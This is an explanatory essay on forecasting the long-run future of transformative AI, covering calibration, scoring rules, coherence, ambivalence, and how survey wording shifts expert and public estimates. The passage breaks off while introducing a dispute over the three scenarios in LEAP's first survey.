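# Forming and Checking Credences about the Long-Run Future of Transformative AI

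## What a credence is and how calibration is measured

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. There is no agreed test for whether it has arrived, so forecasters often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead. AGI is roughly AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, although each survey defines it differently. People ask whether and when such systems will arrive, and whether they will leave humanity richer and healthier, dominated by whoever controls the AI, or dead. An answer to the first question doesn't settle the second, so someone can be nearly sure that AGI will arrive by 2040 and have no idea whether its effects will be good.

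Nobody can look up either answer, so forecasters give probabilities, which readers have to judge long before anyone knows the outcome. Many of the best-documented probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict and ran a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Since June 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 domain experts (people who work professionally on the subject of the forecast) who answered at least one of the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. FRI also surveys about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Most of the superforecasters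 earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

The expert panel is a skewed sample. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 14% of the people FRI invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the main results barely changed.

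### Credences, medians and intervals

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Suppose a town has started building a bridge, and a resident thinks there is a 10% chance it will open by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and a 90% chance by the end of 2036. Each figure is a credence, and her credences for all the years together make up her probability distribution. Her median is the end of 2030, because she thinks the bridge is as likely to open before then as after. Her 80% interval runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2036, with a 10% chance on each side. The interval extends further after the median than before it because big projects slip by years and rarely finish years early.

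Now suppose she chose her dates assuming that the bridge would open, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that the town abandons it. Her credence that it opens by the end of 2030 is then 80% of 50%, or 40%.

LEAP's AGI forecasts take this form. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The span from 2039 to 2065 is therefore a 50% interval, and an 80% interval would be wider. Treating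 these figures as one person's gives an unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 of 40% (80% × 50%), and that chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. This is rough, because the figures are medians over many people.

In the same survey, experts and superforecasters estimated how large AI's effects will be by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. "Transformative", as defined above, means about level 9 or higher. On average, experts gave that range a probability of 35% and superforecasters 31.5%.

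Among the experts, 57.5% expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, as did 42% of the public. These shares of people should not be read as credences, because a group in which 57.5% expect a good outcome may contain nobody whose credence in it is 57.5%. Someone who expects a good outcome can also have a small credence in a terrible one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the LEAP experts' probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

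### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated when about 70% of the claims she gives a 70% probability come true, and likewise for every other probability. Her 80% intervals should contain the true value about 80% of the time.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. The base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, is 30%. Tom forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Ines says 10% on 60 of the mornings and 60% on the other 40. It rains on 6 of the 60 and 24 of the 40, so she is perfectly calibrated too. Her forecasts are more useful because she, unlike Tom, has resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

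Petra judges the weather as well as Ines does, but she likes to sound decisive. She says 0% when Ines says 10%, and 100% when Ines says 60%. She still sorts the days as well as Ines does, but her calibration is poor.

Superforecasters stand out partly for their resolution, which is the ability to separate events that will happen from events that will not. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the *Hindustan Times*.

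### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters use a scoring rule to combine calibration and resolution into one number. The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Averaged over the hundred days, Tom scores 0.21, Ines 0.15 and Petra 0.22, so Petra does worse than Tom even though she knows far more about the weather.

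Tom's score of 0.21 is what anyone gets for stating the base rate. Resolution lowers that by 0.06 for both Ines and Petra, and Petra's overconfidence then adds 0.07 to hers. Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that other proper scores can be split in the same way, and that the split works for questions with any finite number of answers, not only yes-or-no questions.

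The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the log score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). The two scores tend to agree on ordinary questions but not on improbable events.

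| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| 0.2% | 0.996 | 6.21 | 0.000004 | 0.002 |

If the event happens, the person who said 2% does worse than the person who said 20% under either rule. But the Brier score cannot go above 1, and a forecast of 2% already scores 0.96. Lowering the forecast to 0.2% adds only about 0.04 to the penalty, even though that is a tenfold cut in the stated probability. Under the log score, each tenfold cut adds 2.30, without limit, and a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty.

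A good average Brier score is therefore weak evidence that somebody can tell 2% from 0.2%. If events each have a 2% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 0.2% will, on average, score worse than one who always says 2% by 0.0003 per question on the Brier score and 0.028 on the log score. Even under the log score, the difference may take many questions to appear. After fifty, there is a 36% chance that none of the events has happened, which would put the overconfident forecaster ahead under both rules. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe involves credences this small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave such a catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A government might reasonably act on the higher figure and ignore the lower one, but an ordinary track record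 would not show which forecaster to trust at that level.

The log score also depends only on the probability given to the answer that came true, which matters for questions about dates. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that it is essentially the only strictly proper rule with this property when there are more than two possible answers. If a forecaster spreads her credence over ten decades and AGI arrives in the 2040s, her score depends on the credence she gave the 2040s and not on how she divided the rest.

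A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating her true credence. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) works through an example in which her credence is 60%. If she reports 60%, she expects a Brier penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she reports 90% to sound surer, she expects 0.33. In general, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where p is her credence and f is her forecast, so it is lowest only when f = p.

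Many natural-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that gap, the same woman expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting honestly and 0.40 for claiming certainty, so she does better by exaggerating. The everyday habit of asking whether somebody "got it right" has a different fault. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a rule based only on which side of 50% a forecast fell cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side, such as 2% and 20%.

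For this reason, LEAP pays its accuracy prizes according to proper scoring rules. This gives forecasters a real incentive on questions about next year, but probably does little on questions about 2100.

### One event, decades away

Measuring calibration requires many outcomes, but transformative AI will arrive once or never. If someone gives it a 20% chance and it arrives, her Brier score is 0.64, and we learn little about whether 20% was a sensible credence.

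The long wait for outcomes also makes it harder for forecasters to improve, because people get better at forecasting by finding out that they were wrong. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, expect experts' knowledge to improve their forecasts only to the extent that they can get feedback on their accuracy. Someone forecasting the state of the world in 2100 gets no such feedback. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that researchers have to study short-range questions because no scientist wants to wait fifty years for a result. The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored are a rare exception.

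A single credence about the long-run future can therefore be "calibrated" only in a weaker sense than a forecast of rain can. The nearest substitute is a good record on questions that do get answers. Murphy and colleagues designed LEAP's questions to resolve at dates from the end of 2025 to many years out, so that FRI can see whether the people who do well early also hold distinctive views about the long run. Such records call for caution, partly because the superforecasters earned their reputations on short-term geopolitical questions, which are quite different from questions about the effects of a new technology in 2080. Questions about AI are also not independent of one another. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and raises the possibility that the misses amount to one big correlated failure. Forty AI questions might then provide little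 more information than one, and a good or bad run would be weaker evidence of the forecaster's skill than it seems.

Coherence, meaning that a person's credences are consistent with each other, can be checked without waiting to see what happens. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. People who add the yearly chances get 100%, and people who average them get 1%, both of which are inconsistent with those assumptions.

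A person who gives 10% to an AI-caused catastrophe this century and 6% to a catastrophe from any cause is incoherent, because the second category includes the first. If she had given 8% to both, her combined Brier penalty would have been lower whether there was no catastrophe, one without AI, or one caused by AI. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* treats this as a general connection between incoherent forecasts and sure losses under proper rules. LEAP's medians are coherent in this respect, with 5% by 2100 for a catastrophe caused by AI and 10% for one from any cause. But coherence is a weak test, since a person who puts 0.001% on every disaster, or 90% on every disaster, may still be coherent.

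People often start forming a credence with the outside view, an estimate based on the record of similar cases. The inside view is an estimate based on a causal account of the case at hand. To predict when a bridge will open, a forecaster taking the outside view checks how late other bridges opened, while one taking the inside view studies the drawings and the contractor. Good forecasters usually start with a base rate and adjust it modestly. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts suspect AI may be a field where this method does worse than reasoning from first principles. If so, a habit that gave a forecaster an excellent record in other fields could mislead her about AI.

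Probability theory limits how far evidence should move a credence, whatever its starting point. Suppose a woman's credence in a claim is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and she learns something three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds should become 3 to 9, which is a credence of 25%. She would underreact by staying at 10% and overreact by moving to 80%. She also should not expect her credence to drift in a particular direction, because if she expects to hold 25% next year, she already has reason to hold 25% now.

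Asking a panel the same question twice shows such movements. Between LEAP's first round and its eighth, nine months later, experts' average expected level for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. One rise may be a reasonable response to an eventful year. If the averages keep rising in later rounds, that would begin to suggest that the forecasters are responding to news too slowly, and FRI could notice this well before 2040.

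## Turning mixed feelings about AI into expectations

Most people start thinking about AI's long-run future with a feeling, often a mixed one, rather than a probability. The same mixed feeling can reflect quite different states of mind. Suppose a pollster asks four people how they feel about AI, and all four answer "equally concerned and excited".

Nadia is ambivalent, meaning that she evaluates the same thing both positively and negatively. She loves the idea of AI that finds cures and hates the idea of AI that watches everybody. Karl is indifferent. He hardly ever thinks about AI and picked the middle answer because it committed him to nothing. Mei is uncertain about what will happen, because she thinks AI will turn out either wonderfully or terribly and can't tell which. Owen firmly expects both benefits and harms. He is confident that AI will lengthen lives and equally confident that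 it will put many people out of work.

One way to tell these states apart is to imagine giving each person a reliable history of the next forty years. Mei's uncertainty would disappear as she read it. Nadia might still be ambivalent, because she could learn exactly what AI did and still love some of it and hate the rest. Owen would check whether he had been right on both counts, and Karl probably wouldn't read it. A person can be in more than one of these states at once. Nadia, for example, may be unsure as well as ambivalent.

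### How psychologists measure ambivalence

Psychologists distinguish objective ambivalence, which is the presence of opposed evaluations in a person's mind, from subjective ambivalence, which is the conflict the person feels. Somebody can have the first without much of the second, because opposed thoughts cause a feeling of conflict only when they are active and relevant. To measure subjective ambivalence, researchers ask people how torn or undecided they feel. To measure objective ambivalence, they ask for positive and negative evaluations separately and often combine the answers with the Griffin formula:

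objective ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

Here P is the number (or strength) of a person's positive evaluations, and N is the same for the negative ones. The first part of the formula increases with the total of P and N, and the second part subtracts the difference between them. If Nadia lists six good things about AI and five bad ones, she scores 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. Karl, who can think of one of each, scores 1 − 0 = 1. An enthusiast with six good things and one bad one scores 3.5 − 5 = −1.5.

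Nadia and Karl would both score near the middle of a single scale from "bad" to "good". *Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which attitudes towards robots looked neutral on such a scale, although the participants were ambivalent by both measures and more aroused than neutral people would be.

The formula can give the same score to people with different mixes of feelings. It equals one and a half times the smaller number minus half the larger one, so a person with four good thoughts and two bad ones scores 1, as Karl does. A low score can therefore mean near-indifference or a mild lean with real reservations, and it helps to look at P and N as well. Stapels and Eyssel point out that counting thoughts also ignores their strength. Someone with five strong positive thoughts and five weak negative ones scores 5, the same as someone with five strong thoughts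 on each side.

Their own experiment tested whether a more autonomous robot makes people more ambivalent. They gave 163 German university students a description of VIVA, a home robot about as tall as a primary-school child. Some students read about a VIVA that plays music on command, and the others read about one that notices its owner's nod and suggests music. All the students then listed their positive and negative thoughts about having VIVA at home.

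Autonomy made no difference to objective ambivalence, which averaged 2.12 for the obedient robot and 2.02 for the autonomous one. Subjective ambivalence was slightly higher for the autonomous robot (4.27 against 3.96 on a scale from 1 to 7), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for each student's comfort with technology. Still, it would be wrong to conclude from this that autonomy doesn't matter.

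The students rated the autonomous VIVA 4.55 out of 7 for autonomy and the obedient one 4.18. They saw little difference between the two descriptions, which made the test weak.

The students were clearly ambivalent about both versions. They mentioned help with everyday life 241 times and privacy or data security 143 times, while threats such as the robot "becoming autonomous" came up only 22 times. Each extra point of subjective ambivalence was associated with 45% higher odds of refusing to live with the robot, but ambivalence did not predict whether a student would meet VIVA in another study. These lists contain no probabilities, so a student who wrote "could be hacked" may have thought the chance was 1% or 90%.

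### Polls on concern and excitement

The best-known poll question on mixed feelings about AI comes from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results for US adults since 2021.

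| Survey | More excited | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |

Nearly all the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Pew's 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the first survey with the current wording gave almost the same result, so the wording does not explain the later jump. The totals have been flat since the summer of 2023, but concern has risen among young adults. According to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026), the share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who are more concerned than excited rose from 40% to 55% between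 2024 and 2026, while it held steady or fell among older Americans.

The 37% who chose the mixed answer in June 2026 could include Nadia, Karl, Mei and Owen. Pew offered no "neither" or "not sure" on this question, and only 1% of people skipped it. When Pew asked in the same survey how AI will affect the number of US jobs over 20 years, 14% chose "not sure". Some of the 37% would probably have chosen "not sure" about their feelings if Pew had offered it. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in some middle-income countries, around four in ten adults or more are unsure how AI will affect the number of jobs.

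Pew's question about feelings is also about daily life and doesn't mention the long run. Someone frustrated with his bank's chatbot can be more concerned than excited and still expect AI to cure most cancers by 2060. Pew's international results give some reason to keep feelings and expectations separate. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 55% of adults across 18 high-income countries expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 36% across 18 middle-income countries. The gap in general concern is smaller, at 40% compared with 31%, and concern is much less closely related to national income than expectations about jobs or inequality are.

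In Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, a median of 41% gave the mixed answer and 37% said they were "more concerned", according to the Hungarian news report *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (444.hu, 2026). A year earlier, Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reported 42% and 34% for 25 countries. The two surveys covered different sets of countries, so the higher figure for concern does not establish a trend.

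Gallup also surveyed 37 countries and published its results within days of Pew's, but appeared to find the opposite. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of them. Diego-Rosell (2026), writing for Gallup in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, also concludes that optimism outweighs concern, though worry is high in Western countries. Both polls can be accurate. When a poll offers a mixed answer, many ambivalent people choose it and aren't counted on either side. If the poll asks only which way they lean, they have to pick a side, and a slight lean among them can reverse the overall result.

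Asking about excitement and nervousness separately keeps some of the information that a single question loses. The polling company Ipsos (2026) found that, on average across 32 countries, 56% of people under 35 were excited about AI and 52% were nervous. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% were both, and as many as 52% could have been.

### Expecting good and bad outcomes at once

AI researchers also have mixed expectations, and a large survey recorded them as probabilities. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025. They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Each respondent then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run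 impact on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

68% of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. For example, a researcher might put 25% on extremely good, 40% on good, 15% on neutral, 15% on bad and 5% on extremely bad. She is a net optimist because she gives good outcomes a total of 65% and bad ones 20%, but she also gives a 5% chance to something like extinction.

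Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, which implies that about four in five of those who were not net optimists did so. Net optimists were therefore less likely to do so, but knowing that someone is an optimist is surprisingly little help in predicting whether they take disaster seriously.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%, down from 14% in a similar 2022 survey. These estimates are three years old, and researchers may well have changed their minds. The estimates are also conditional on the machines existing, so a researcher who doubts that the machines will ever exist has a lower unconditional credence that they will cause an extremely bad outcome.

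Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The researchers acknowledge that the answers don't show whether a scenario worries people because it is likely or because it would be disastrous. This is a good reason not to treat the answers as forecasts.

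LEAP's spring 2026 question about AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years was simpler. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 69.8% of superforecasters expected a somewhat or very positive impact, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. These percentages don't show how many of the remaining respondents expected harm and how many expected benefits and harms to cancel out.

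In 2025 Pew Research Center published a comparison that does separate those groups.

| AI's impact on the US over 20 years | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 56% | 17% |
| Negative | 15% | 35% |
| Equally positive and negative | 23% | 33% |
| Not sure | 6% | 16% |

Experts look almost equally optimistic in the two surveys, but the public looks far less optimistic in Pew's. The surveys differ in their samples and questions as well as their dates, so the gap doesn't show that public optimism more than doubled in a year.

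Using LEAP's more detailed questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 72.7% of experts expect AI to make people better at solving problems, while 68.4% expect it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 41% of them expect both effects and so have mixed views, like Owen.

Other LEAP forecasts are also mixed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both experts and superforecasters put the chance that AI causes a major harmful event by 2050 above 50%, even though most of them expect AI to be good for the country overall. Another of its reports, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, describes forecasts of large gains in health and income but almost no change in life satisfaction by 2040. Some forecasters expected disappointments alongside the gains, writing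 that wealth from AI would not be broadly shared or that people might lose their sense of purpose.

### Ambivalence, accuracy and "fifty-fifty"

Mixed feelings may help a forecaster. In 2013 the psychologist Laura Rees and her colleagues reported that people who felt emotionally ambivalent made more accurate judgements, apparently because they were more open to other perspectives. Iris Schneider and colleagues later found that habitually ambivalent people were less prone to some common biases, such as attributing a stranger's behaviour to his character and overlooking his circumstances. Stapels and Eyssel note that earlier research links ambivalence to more systematic thinking, but also to unpleasant feelings and delayed choices.

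None of this shows that ambivalent people forecast the world of 2060 better. Estimating a quantity or judging a stranger is very different from forecasting a new technology over several decades, and Schneider's results are correlations. If the benefit comes from considering other perspectives, a forecaster can get it without feeling torn. She can write down the strongest argument for expecting the outcome she thinks unlikely and see whether it changes her credence.

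Ambivalence can also mislead people when they turn it into a probability. Nadia has six good thoughts about AI and five bad ones. These thoughts are evaluations, and their balance isn't evidence of how often futures like ours go well, so it gives her no reason to put the probability of a good outcome at 50%.

People also say 50% when they have no idea. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who answer "50%" mean the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty" rather than a chance of one in two. Such answers can badly distort the mean. Suppose 80 people give an AI catastrophe a 5% chance, and 20 others say 50% because they don't know. The median is 5%, but the mean is 14%, almost three times what anyone with an actual estimate believes.

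The problem remains when a question offers more than two answers. A person with no idea who has to divide 100% among the possible outcomes may split it evenly, putting 50% on each of two or 20% on each of five. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, which listed five outcomes, that person would be among the 38% of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

### Writing down the expectations

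Nadia can turn her feelings into credences by listing distinct outcomes, giving each a probability, and separately recording how good or bad each would be. She decides to consider humanity as a whole in 2060.

Her first list is "cures, surveillance, job losses". All three could happen, so their probabilities don't have to sum to 100%. She replaces the list with five complete futures that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. She then estimates a 55% chance that AI will be transformative by 2060 and divides that 55% among the four futures in which it is. In the last column, she rates each future against a world without transformative AI, which she sets at 0.

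| The world in 2060 | Credence | How good or bad |
|---|---|---|
| AI has not been transformative | 45% | 0 |
| Transformative AI, most people much better off | 30% | +60 |
| Transformative AI, gains and losses roughly balanced for most people | 15% | +10 |
| Transformative AI, most people worse off, no existential catastrophe | 7% | −40 |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 3% | −100 |

If AI does become transformative, Nadia's figures imply about a 55% chance (30 ÷ 55) that most people end up much better off and about a 5% chance (3 ÷ 55) of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. She is fairly optimistic, which was not clear from her answer to the pollster.

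Multiplying each credence by its rating and adding the results gives +13.7. If she decides that −100 is far too mild a rating for the end of humanity and changes it to −1,000, the total falls to −13.3, even though her probabilities are the same. Someone who shares all her credences could therefore be much more frightened than she is, and arguing with him about the chance of catastrophe would be a waste of time.

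Nadia should also check that her probabilities don't depend on how she drew up the list. She can split "most people worse off" into a future where the main cause is lost work and one where it is anything else, which should still total 7%. If she gives each of them 5% because every line seems to deserve a few points, she has not yet formed a stable view.

The cures and job losses from her first list still matter, and she can give each its own credence. These don't have to sum to 100%. If she puts 70% on AI having greatly reduced deaths from cancer by 2060 and 60% on a smaller share of adults having paid work, she must give at least 30% to both happening. Owen might put 90% on each, which commits him to at least 80% for both. Each claim needs more exact wording, since two people in 2060 who agreed on the facts could disagree about whether AI had "greatly reduced" deaths from cancer.

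## Wording a question that can be answered

Suppose Nadia and Owen both predict that AI will have "greatly reduced" deaths from cancer by 2060. In 2060, people of any given age are a third less likely to die of cancer than they were in 2026. But there are twice as many old people, so the yearly number of cancer deaths has risen by about a third. Owen says the prediction came true because the risk at each age fell, while Nadia says it failed because more people die of cancer each year, even though they agree on every fact.

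Definitions of AGI cause the same trouble. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said AGI already exists. Cybernews defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. LEAP uses a stricter definition, and in spring 2026 its median expert gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives before 2100. A researcher could agree with both answers if she thinks today's systems meet Cybernews's definition but are far from meeting LEAP's.

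The meaning of "catastrophe" varies just as much. The research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts judged that 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. The two results are compatible because they use different thresholds. MIT FutureTech's was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, which Hurricane Katrina would meet because it did more than $100 billion of damage. LEAP's was the death of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people.

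### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,714 AI researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. In the same survey, 774 researchers answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for that gave a 50% chance by 2116.

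The two dates should be close together. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do everything that a surgeon, a plumber or anyone else does at work. Anyone who gives machines a 50% chance of mastering every task by 2047 should give at least a 50% chance that every occupation will be automatable by then.

The definition covers every task, including noticing which task matters and fitting them all together, which answers the objection that a job is more than a list of tasks. Even if the definition left that work out, 69 years is a long time for machines to take to learn it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers expect AI to do everything better than people and then sit idle for several generations, including two in which AIs do the AI research.

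Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that the researchers forecasting tasks, unlike those forecasting occupations, were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This probably explains only a little of the gap. A researcher who saw a 20% chance of a disruption that rules out full automation would lower her figure for 2047 from 50% to 40%. That drop is far too small to move the year she reaches 50% to 2116.

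The other difference seems a more promising explanation. Before forecasting full automation, researchers gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They had therefore just pictured a hard case in detail, whereas "every task" is abstract and easy to agree to.

Some respondents may also have misread the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the instruction for both milestones was "Think feasibility, not adoption", so it doesn't matter whether any employer replaces its staff. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation of labour as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". That reading would explain the gap, but it contradicts the instruction. If specialists who write about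 the survey can misread it this way, some respondents probably did too.

The gap has appeared every time. The latest survey in the series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but respondents completed it in December 2024. The last row below shows its results, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
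|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, so the wording affects the dates but not the direction of change. The newest row needs some caution because AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got answers from about 10%. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts found its names. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

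In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that writers have reported the 2047 date far more widely than the 2116 one. He prefers to combine the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them stops writers from picking whichever date suits them. But 2073 is a compromise between conflicting answers, and it depends on his decision to use the median of the individual forecasts, a choice in which he has very little confidence. It would be more informative to ask the same researcher both questions, show her the conflict and ask which answer she wants to change.

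### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied how respondents gave their forecasts. Half received a probability, such as 50%, and gave the number of years within which AI would reach the milestone with that probability. The other half received a number of years, such as 20, and gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone by then. Both formats trace the same curve of probability over time, so the answers should match.

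People who named a year put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who named a probability put it 34 years away. The raw answers Adamczewski published show the same pattern before any curve-fitting.

| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
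| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The two effects add up. The typical AI researcher gives full automation a 50% chance by 2043 under one wording and a 10% chance by 2073 under another. A newspaper could report either figure as expert opinion.

It isn't clear why this happens. Perhaps people asked for a year seldom name one they won't live to see, and people asked for a probability start low for anything they find hard to picture. A forecaster can still use the effect to check herself. If Nadia names 2045 as the year by which transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving, she can ask herself a week later how likely it is to arrive by 2045. If she now says 30%, she has not settled on a credence yet.

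The format of the number can matter far more when the probabilities are tiny. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who answered with a percentage gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Neither figure deserves much trust, because few people will enter a percentage as small as 0.00001%, and examples of rare accidents may encourage people to think of extinction as another one.

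The effect of wording is sometimes smaller. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about outcomes as bad as extinction, between 38% and 51% gave them at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's phrasing. That difference is big enough to change a headline, but under every version a large minority or a slim majority took the risk seriously.

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

A question can also produce a number that looks like a probability but isn't one. In LEAP's first survey, FRI described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The "moderate" scenario lies between these two.

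FRI's announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. Readers raised two objections.

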